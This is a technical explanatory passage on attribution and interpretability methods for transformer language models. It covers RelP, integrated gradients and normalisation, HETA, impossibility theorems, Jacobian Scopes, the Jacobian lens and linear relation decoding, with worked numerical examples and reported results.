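### Patching with frozen derivatives

Attribution patching, as described in the section on softmax attention, estimates the effect of replacing an activation by multiplying the difference between two activations by a gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the difference and replaced the gradient:

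estimated effect = (n_patch − n_original) · ρ.

Here n_original and n_patch are a component's activations on the two prompts, and ρ is the derivative of the model's output score after freezing. In the tests on single components, the researchers froze the normalisation denominators and the gates inside GELU and SiLU, but not the attention weights. They also halved the gradient at the product in gated feedforward blocks. The method takes no more compute than attribution patching.

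In the test, the model had to predict the final name in prompts such as "Then, B and A went to the [place]. B gave a [object] to A", where A and B are names. The researchers compared each method's estimates with the true effects from activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. The table gives the correlations for four of the eight models.

| Component and method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2 7B |
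|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, attribution patching | 0.753 | 0.740 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Residual stream, RelP | 0.968 | 0.853 | 0.769 | 0.549 |
| Attention outputs, attribution patching | 0.979 | 0.461 | 0.942 | 0.395 |
| Attention outputs, RelP | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.956 | 0.569 |
| Feedforward outputs, attribution patching | 0.195 | 0.006 | 0.910 | 0.471 |
| Feedforward outputs, RelP | 0.992 | 0.956 | 0.952 | 0.622 |

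For the feedforward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the ordinary gradient gave estimates with almost no linear relation to the true effects. RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 has no gated feedforward blocks, so the improvement there must come from freezing LayerNorm and GELU, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Frozen derivatives mispredict small edits but predict patching better than ordinary derivatives do. This is because patching is usually a large edit, and for GELU the frozen factor Φ(a) is the average slope between zero and a, while the ordinary derivative is the slope at a alone. Suppose a patch moves a GELU input from −1 to 2, which raises the true output by 2.11. The slope at −1 is slightly negative and predicts a fall of 0.25, whereas the frozen factor predicts a rise of 0.48. For the reverse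 patch, the true change is −2.11, the ordinary prediction is −3.26 and the frozen prediction is −2.93. The frozen predictions are closer in both directions, but still poor.

Correlation measures whether the estimates rise and fall with the true effects, not whether they are the right size. The results for Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, are also much weaker than the rest. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP only with plain attribution patching, so the experiment doesn't show how it compares with AtP\*, the corrected version that recomputes the softmax.

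In a further experiment, researchers looked for the internal features that make Pythia-70M match a verb to its subject, such as "like" to "managers" in "the athlete that the managers like". They selected features by their scores, switched off the rest by setting them to their average values, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. RelP's selections did about as well as those of integrated gradients, which needed ten steps for each estimate.

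### Relevance as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) puts gradients and a large family of LRP rules into one framework by treating the backward pass as a game between two players. Play starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time, from a neuron to one of its inputs. The turn stays with the same player if the connecting weight is positive and passes to the opponent if it is negative. In one version of the game, the gradient at an input is the total weight of the paths that arrive there on one player's turn minus the total for the other player.

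Another version reproduces the αβ rule, an LRP rule that handles supporting and opposing contributions separately. It multiplies the supporting share of the relevance by α and the opposing share by β, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. In the two-token head, the contributions of 0.731 and −0.269 lead to quite different scores:

| Rule | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
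| In proportion to the contributions | 0.731 | −0.269 | 0.462 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0.462 | 0 | 0.462 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 0.924 | −0.462 | 0.462 |

All three conserve the output, so conservation can't decide between them. This is an additional choice, separate from the choice of what to freeze.

The framework's exact results hold for ReLU networks, but for transformers they depend on freezing the attention patterns, LayerNorm statistics and GELU gates. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, an adjusted version of the game achieved the best attribution localisation score, 0.711, compared with 0.644 for the best existing methods and 0.411 for the plain gradient. This score measures how much of the attribution falls inside the object's outline. Letting the full gradient through the attention blocks, with the other settings unchanged, lowered the score to 0.624.

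Another test replaces the most highly ranked pixels first and measures how well the model maintains its prediction, so a lower score is better. AttnLRP scored best at 6.43, compared with 7.48 for the version that had scored best on localisation and 8.08 for the plain gradient. A network may use the background as well as the object, so a map confined to the object can leave out evidence that affected the prediction. The paper acknowledges this problem.

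It also reports the effect of replacing the network's trained weights with random ones. For the version of the game that reproduces the αβ rule exactly, the new attribution maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method tested. Much of such a map can therefore come from the image and the architecture. The distribution of paths through the network, measured with a separate distance, changed almost completely.

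### Integrated gradients and the zero baseline

Integrated gradients satisfies conservation without freezing anything. It moves the input from a baseline x′ to x along a straight line and gives each entry the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dt, with the derivative taken at x′ + t(x − x′).

By the chain rule, the scores sum to the integral of the output's rate of change along the line from x′ to x, which is f(x) − f(x′). This holds even if the true gradient does not reconstruct the output at any point on the line.

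With normalisation, though, almost all the change can happen in a tiny part of the line. For a zero baseline, the input is tx, and RMSNorm gives

y(t) = γ ⊙ tx / √(t²m + ε),

where m is the mean squared entry of x. When ε is much smaller than m, the output reaches half its final length when

t√m / √(t²m + ε) = 1/2.

Squaring both sides gives 4t²m = t²m + ε, so

t = √(ε/(3m)).

For m = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is about 0.0006, so half the change takes place before the input has moved a thousandth of the distance.

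Conservation breaks down in practice because software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Taking the gradient at the middle of each of 100 equal intervals recovers only about 8 per cent of the output. Taking it at the start of each interval gives about ten times the output, because the first point is then zero, where the slope is 1,000. Using more points near zero would solve the numerical problem.

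Even when the integral is exact, the individual scores depend on ε, a constant whose only purpose is to prevent division by zero. For the input (3, 4), let f be the first RMSNorm output, 0.849. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the exact scores are 5.12 for the 3 and −4.27 for the 4. Changing ε to 10⁻⁵ leaves the output at 0.849 but changes the scores to 4.49 and −3.65. Both pairs sum to the output, but each score is several times larger than the output in magnitude. This happens because the gradient near zero is roughly proportional to 1/t, so the individual integrals grow in magnitude with the logarithm of 1/ε while their sum stays fixed.

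The concentration near zero also occurs in a whole network. In the two-dimensional network from the section on combined errors, the output is zero for a zero embedding. As soon as the embedding is large enough for ε not to matter, the block contributes its full (1, 3), and the output jumps to (0.447, 1.342). The rest of the path only moves it to (0.632, 1.265). Most of the integrated gradient therefore comes from embeddings close to zero, which don't correspond to any actual token.

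A different baseline, such as the embedding of a padding token, can avoid this jump. The scores then describe the difference between two outputs, so their meaning depends on which baseline the researcher chose.

### Adding curvature

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that gradients and integrated gradients both miss influence where the function is flat. Their example is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2). The gradient is zero everywhere on the line from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), but moving x₁ from there to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1. Integrated gradients still satisfies conservation, because the output is zero at both ends of the line. However, the example shows that its scores can't predict what happens off that line.

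HETA gives each earlier token i a score for its influence on the predicted token:

score = Mᵢ (βSᵢ + γKᵢ).

Mᵢ estimates how much information flows from token i to the prediction, using attention weights and the sizes of the value vectors. Sᵢ estimates the second derivatives of the predicted token's log-probability with respect to token i's embedding. Kᵢ measures how much the model's predicted distribution changes when token i is masked. The experiments set both β and γ to 0.5.

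The second derivatives don't solve the flatness problem that motivates them. An inactive ReLU has a gradient and second derivative of zero. For the smooth function log(1 + eᶻ), another of the paper's examples, both derivatives are about 0.000045 at z = −10. Only the masking term tests a large change directly. The formula for estimating Sᵢ also leaves out interactions between tokens, because it uses only the curvature within one token's embedding.

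Pramanik and colleagues still report large improvements. The Soft-NC metric perturbs the input according to the scores and measures how the model's output distribution changes. On a test of long-range dependencies, HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J 6B and 9.9 with Llama 3.1 70B, while the best competing methods scored 2.05 and 1.55. Removing any of HETA's three components lowered the results. Its masking term measures something close to what Soft-NC measures, which may explain part of the lead.

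Another test used 2,000 texts, each with a story passage followed by a science passage and a science question. Attribution should fall on the science passage. The metric is defined as the attribution on the science passage minus the attribution on the story, after scaling the total to one. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 across four models, and integrated gradients scored below zero. HETA's attributions are never negative, so its score cannot exceed 1 under that definition, and the published figures must include some further scaling. The science passage also always comes second, which favours any method that gives more weight to recent tokens.

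None of the methods in the main comparison freezes gates or denominators, so the results don't show whether curvature and masking work better than LRP with the repairs described above. HETA's scores don't conserve the output either, and because they have no sign, they can't separate tokens that supported the prediction from tokens that opposed it.

### Conservation and counterfactuals

If a network outputs zero when all its inputs are zero, conservation guarantees that the scores correctly predict the effect of setting every input to zero at once, because the output falls by f(x) and the scores add up to f(x). The scores can still be wrong about the effect of changing only some of the inputs. For the product 2 × 3 = 6, an equal split gives each factor a score of 3, but setting either factor to zero lowers the output by 6.

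*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a much more general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the output and its baseline value. It is linear if its scores for a sum of functions equal the sums of its scores for each function. The theorem also assumes a varied set of possible models, including functions made of many linear pieces.

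Under these conditions, for any score a feature could have and any behaviour as that feature varies near its current value, some model in the set has both. The score therefore does not restrict the model's local behaviour.

A case with one input shows how this works. Take the functions

f(x) = ReLU(x)/2 and g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 7.5).

Suppose the functions f and g are both 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 5 at x = 10. A complete attribution method gives x a score of 5 in both cases, because its scores must add up to the total change from the baseline. But raising x to 11 increases f to 5.5 and lowers g to 4. The effect of a small change depends on the slope at x = 10, which the score does not determine because a function can bend between the baseline and that point.

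An attribution score may not show, for example, whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's result. If the model could be either of two functions like these, a test that uses only the score can do no better than random guessing. Running the model with a higher income would answer the question immediately.

The theorem's assumption about the set of models matters. In ReLU networks without biases, gradient × input is complete and linear, and dividing a score by its nonzero input gives the true derivative, so the sign of the output's response to a small change in that input is known. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because these networks are homogeneous of degree 1 and can't bend along a line from zero, while g needs a bias to bend there. Transformers don't have this restriction.

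Frozen scores have the same weakness, though the theorem doesn't directly cover them because they depend on how a network's function is written as well as on the function itself. In the RMSNorm example, the 4 has the larger frozen score, 1.131, but raising the 4 lowers the output. The theorem also doesn't show that scores are useless for every trained model. RelP's correlations with activation patching are evidence that frozen derivatives can predict some interventions, and only testing them against those interventions can establish that they do.

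Ali and colleagues used their repaired scores to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews. They ranked the names in the reviews by their contribution to a positive rating. Names such as "lee", "barry" and "coen" came near the top, and "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" near the bottom. They see an advantage in not needing artificial counterfactual sentences. The scores show how the names contributed with the attention weights and denominators held fixed, but not whether a review containing "chan" would get a better rating with "lee" in its place. Answering that requires running the model on the changed review.

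Individual scores can fail on simple functions too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result that needs only one group of correlated features, and contrasts this with the complex functions that Bilodeau and colleagues assume. It also proves a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features. In the product 2 × 3, removing either factor or both loses 6, so a single score of 6 for the pair is correct in every case. Two separate scores cannot do this by addition, because each would have to be 6 and their sum would also have to be 6.

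## Where the ordinary Jacobian remains useful

The ordinary Jacobian predicts how a network responds to small changes, even when it does not reproduce the output. Several methods for language models rely on this. Jacobian Scopes rank prompt tokens by how strongly a small change to each one could affect the prediction. The Jacobian lens translates internal activations into words, and linear relation decoding approximates how a model recalls facts.

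### Scoring tokens by sensitivity

Let y be the vector that the unembedding matrix W_U multiplies, after the final normalisation, and let J_t be its Jacobian with respect to the embedding of token t. *Jacobian Scopes* chooses a direction v and gives each token the influence score

‖vᵀJ_t‖,

where the double bars mean length. If the embedding changes by a small vector δ, the quantity vᵀy changes by approximately vᵀJ_tδ. Among all changes of length ε, the largest effect is ε‖vᵀJ_t‖, which occurs when δ points along vᵀJ_t.

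Suppose vᵀJ_t is (3, −4) and the token's embedding is (4, 3). The influence score is 5, so a change of length 0.01 can alter vᵀy by up to 0.05. The token's total gradient × input score is 3·4 − 4·3 = 0, because scaling the embedding up has no effect.

One backward pass gives the scores of all tokens. The choice of v determines what they measure:

- Semantic Scope uses the row of W_U for a chosen token, so it measures how strongly that token's logit, its score before the softmax, can change.
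- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y alters the predicted probabilities most. This is the leading eigenvector of F = W_Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W_U, where p contains the predicted probabilities.
- Temperature Scope uses y divided by its own length. It measures how strongly that length can change, and a longer y makes the prediction more confident.

Fisher Scope captures a change that an ordinary gradient can't. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is zero before the input changes and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero for every token. Its leading term is therefore quadratic, ½δᵀJ_tᵀFJ_tδ, and contains only first derivatives of the network. The terms with the network's second derivatives vanish because they are multiplied by the divergence's gradient with respect to the network's output, which is also zero.

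Temperature Scope works only because the entries of the learned gain γ in the final RMSNorm are unequal. If they were equal, y would have the same length for every prompt, and the scores would be zero apart from the effect of ε.

### Removing the highest-ranked tokens

*Jacobian Scopes* tests these rankings on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, which usually requires the whole passage. In IWSLT2017, it predicts the last word of an English translation that follows the German text. For 1,000 passages from each dataset, the researchers set the embeddings of the highest-ranked 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens to zero and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct token. A larger drop means a better ranking.

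The table gives one dataset for each model.

| Model and dataset | Random | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, translation | −0.19 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | −0.25 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
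| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Gemma 3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B, translation | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

Fisher or Temperature Scope significantly outperformed the best baseline in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average improvement was between 0.029 and 0.162, or about 3 to 12 per cent of the baseline's score. On translation, the result for Qwen2.5 1.5B was inconclusive, and integrated gradients outperformed the scopes with Gemma 3 4B. Each comparison used the best scope and the best baseline from the same results, which slightly favours the scopes because there were three of them and only two gradient baselines.

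The gradient × input baseline here is the length of the vector of products, not their sum, so positive and negative entries don't cancel. Semantic Scope is the same calculation without multiplying by the embedding. Its average was better than the baseline's in six combinations and worse in the other six, so the improvement seems to come from choosing a direction that reflects the whole prediction, not from leaving out the multiplication.

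When the researchers repeated the test with a padding token's embedding instead of zeros, a scope had the best or joint-best average in all 12 combinations. But the differences were very small in Gemma 3 1B, where all five gradient methods scored −0.80 or −0.81 on LAMBADA.

Replacing an embedding is a large edit, so the first-order approximation doesn't guarantee these results. They show that sensitivity can rank tokens usefully, but not that it predicts the size of each effect. Saturated attention can still give a token a low score. Like HETA's scores, the influence scores are unsigned. None of the baselines freezes gates or denominators, so it's unclear how the scopes compare with repaired attribution methods.

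*Jacobian Scopes* states that its scores are local and don't identify the mechanism inside the model. The scores can also be too high for the first few tokens, which often attract attention regardless of their content. This problem is worse for integrated gradients, because the gradients near the zero baseline are large, fall mostly on the earliest tokens, and dominate the average.

### The Jacobian lens

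Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use an averaged Jacobian to read the residual stream partway through a model. Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. Their Jacobian lens is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓh_ℓ)).

The average covers 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens, all positions t in each sequence, and all positions t′ from t onwards. This gives one matrix per layer, which the researchers apply to any prompt. The highest-scoring words indicate what the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

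The product J_ℓh_ℓ resembles a reconstruction, but the normalisation that follows discards its length, so only an error in its direction can change the words.

For the same reason, the derivatives have to stop before the final normalisation. In the earlier two-dimensional network, the ordinary reconstruction of h is (1, 1), which ranks the two entries equally. If the derivatives continue through the final normalisation, the reconstruction becomes (0.126, −0.063), and normalising that again gives (1.26, −0.63). This ranks the first entry higher, but in the true output, (0.632, 1.265), the second entry is twice as large. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop one layer earlier, because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

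The Jacobian lens was compared with two alternatives. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to the intermediate activation, which amounts to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. The tuned lens uses a linear map and a constant term, trained for each layer to match the model's final prediction. The tests used prompts that require an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On one such prompt, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. It recovered the known intermediate concepts more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets of prompts.

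The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three methods at matching the model's own next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the tuned lens tended to show the answer rather than the intermediate steps. A matrix can therefore be informative even if it reproduces the output badly. The comparison isn't a direct test of reconstruction, though, because the Jacobian lens averages over many texts and includes effects on later tokens.

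Interventions provide stronger evidence than the word lists. Each row of W_UJ_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream associated with one vocabulary token. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the model answered "Soccer". Replacing the activation's component along the "Soccer" direction with an equal component along the "Rugby" direction changed the answer to "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's top five outputs in 88 per cent of trials.

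Gurnee and colleagues also computed the lens with attention weights frozen, by blocking derivatives through the queries and keys. The qualitative results stayed the same, and removing the resulting directions sometimes affected the output more. This version keeps the derivatives of gates and normalisation denominators, so it isn't the detached Jacobian. Ten texts were enough for the lens to outperform the other two lenses, and using more improved it only modestly.

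The lens has a vocabulary of single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to express. In roughly the first third of the layers, its results are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such concepts or whether the averaged Jacobian fails to detect them.

### What the average represents

Yan and colleagues relate the averaged Jacobian to the linear map that best predicts the final activations from the intermediate ones. By Stein's lemma, the average derivative equals the slope of the best-fitting line when the inputs are normally distributed. For f(x) = x³, both are 3 if x has a standard normal distribution. If x is instead −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. The best fit also generally includes a constant term, which the lens omits.

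Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that transformer activations are far from normally distributed, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues analyse departures from normality, so the objection is about how well the approximation holds in practice.

Ostrow and colleagues also criticise the averaging, because an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians that were averaged. They plotted the 100 largest singular values of individual and averaged Jacobians in four open models, and the values for the averages were visibly different. So although the derivative is accurate for small changes on one prompt, that accuracy doesn't extend to the lens, which uses an average.

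They explain which directions survive the averaging. For an input direction v of length 1,

‖J_ℓv‖ = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c.

Here a is the average length of the response to v. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistently the response points the same way, ρ_τ across later token positions and ρ_c across contexts. Suppose the response is (2, 0) in one text and (0, 2) in another. The average length is 2, but the average response is (1, 1), with a length of 1.41, so ρ_c is 0.71. If the responses are instead (2, 0) and (−2, 0), they average to zero, and the lens would miss v even though v strongly affects the output in both texts.

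Ostrow and colleagues tested this account on two-layer transformers trained to predict artificial sequences. Each sequence depended on three hidden variables, and the researchers varied how long the variables lasted, how quickly they changed and how much their meaning depended on context. The lens mostly ranked the corresponding directions in the predicted order. The researchers studied only these toy models, so the theory's predictions for large language models remain untested.

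### Reproductions on open models

*JLence*, a GitHub repository, reimplements the lens for two Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It checks the averaged Jacobian by slightly changing the activations and comparing the actual effect with the predicted one. The errors were between 0.5 and 2.1 per cent. The check on the largest model required a larger change, because rounding errors overwhelmed the effect of a smaller one.

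The reproduction reports success on five of six findings, although the first of the five is that the code computes the lens correctly. In Gemma 2 9B, on a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the Jacobian lens put "Paris" in first place six layers before the logit lens did. Swapping the "France" direction for "China" changed the model's answers about France's capital, language, continent and currency.

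The same swap also changed the model's answer for Germany's capital to Beijing, with a probability of 0.72. In Qwen2.5 7B, that probability stayed at about 0.005. A direction named after one word can therefore affect much more than that word, and how much more varies between models.

*JLence* did not reproduce Gurnee and colleagues' finding that suppressing the lens directions harms multi-step reasoning more than routine text generation. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, removing 40 directions derived from the lens lowered performance on multi-step problems by 35.6 per cent, but removing 40 random ones lowered it by 31.8 per cent. *JLence* tested much smaller models than Anthropic's and chose the directions differently, and either difference could explain the result.

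*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, reports a smaller reproduction. For the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "Spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of Gemma 3 4B, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The article notes that the averaged matrix doesn't predict exactly what the remaining layers will do on a particular prompt, so interventions are still necessary.

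### Linear relation decoding

An earlier method averaged Jacobians over examples of a single relation, such as the instrument a musician plays, and kept the offset. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, considered the function F that turns a subject's activation s at an intermediate layer into the final activation from which the model predicts the answer. For the subject "Miles Davis", the answer is "trumpet". Around one example s₀, they wrote

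F(s) ≈ Ws + b, with b = F(s₀) − Ws₀.

W is the ordinary Jacobian and b is the offset. They averaged both over eight examples of the relation, then multiplied W by a constant β:

F(s) ≈ βWs + b.

For the language model GPT-J, β was 2.25. Without it, the approximation underestimated how much F changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to layer normalisation, which doesn't pass on changes in the scale of its input. The Jacobian may therefore predict the direction of a change well but its size badly.

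With a single example, Ws + b is exact at s₀, but the scaled version gives F(s₀) + 1.25Ws₀. The added error is 1.25 times the reconstruction Ws₀, so it is small only if scaling s barely affects F. The constant β is an empirical correction that improves predictions for other subjects but makes the approximation inexact at s₀.

The researchers tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model already predicted correctly. They counted a success when the approximation and the model gave the same first token. The approximation succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time for almost half of the relations. For company chief executives, however, no linear method exceeded 6 per cent, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly. Replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix and adding only a constant did considerably worse overall, so the slope and the offset both matter.

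Hernandez and colleagues also used the Jacobian to edit facts. To change the final activation from o to o′, they altered the subject's activation by

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o),

using an approximate inverse that ignores the small singular values. For example, this can make the model predict "guitar" for Miles Davis. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the approximation matched the model's predictions. An imperfect reconstruction can therefore still identify a useful direction of change.

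In another test, prompts repeated a falsehood, such as that England's capital is Oslo, and then left the same statement for the model to complete. The model ranked the true answer first in 2 per cent of cases, while the linear approximation, applied to the subject's activation, ranked it first in 54 per cent.

### Which calculation answers which question

The table uses the product x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6.

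| Calculation | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Jacobian | How fast does the output change when an input changes slightly? | 3 per unit of x₁ and 2 per unit of x₂ |
| Jacobian plus offset | What is the output at and near this input? | Approximately 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6 |
| Detached Jacobian | How does the output divide among the inputs if chosen quantities stay fixed? | With x₂ frozen, 6 from x₁ and 0 from x₂ |
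| Direct finite change | What is the output after a particular edit? | Setting x₁ to 0 gives 0 |
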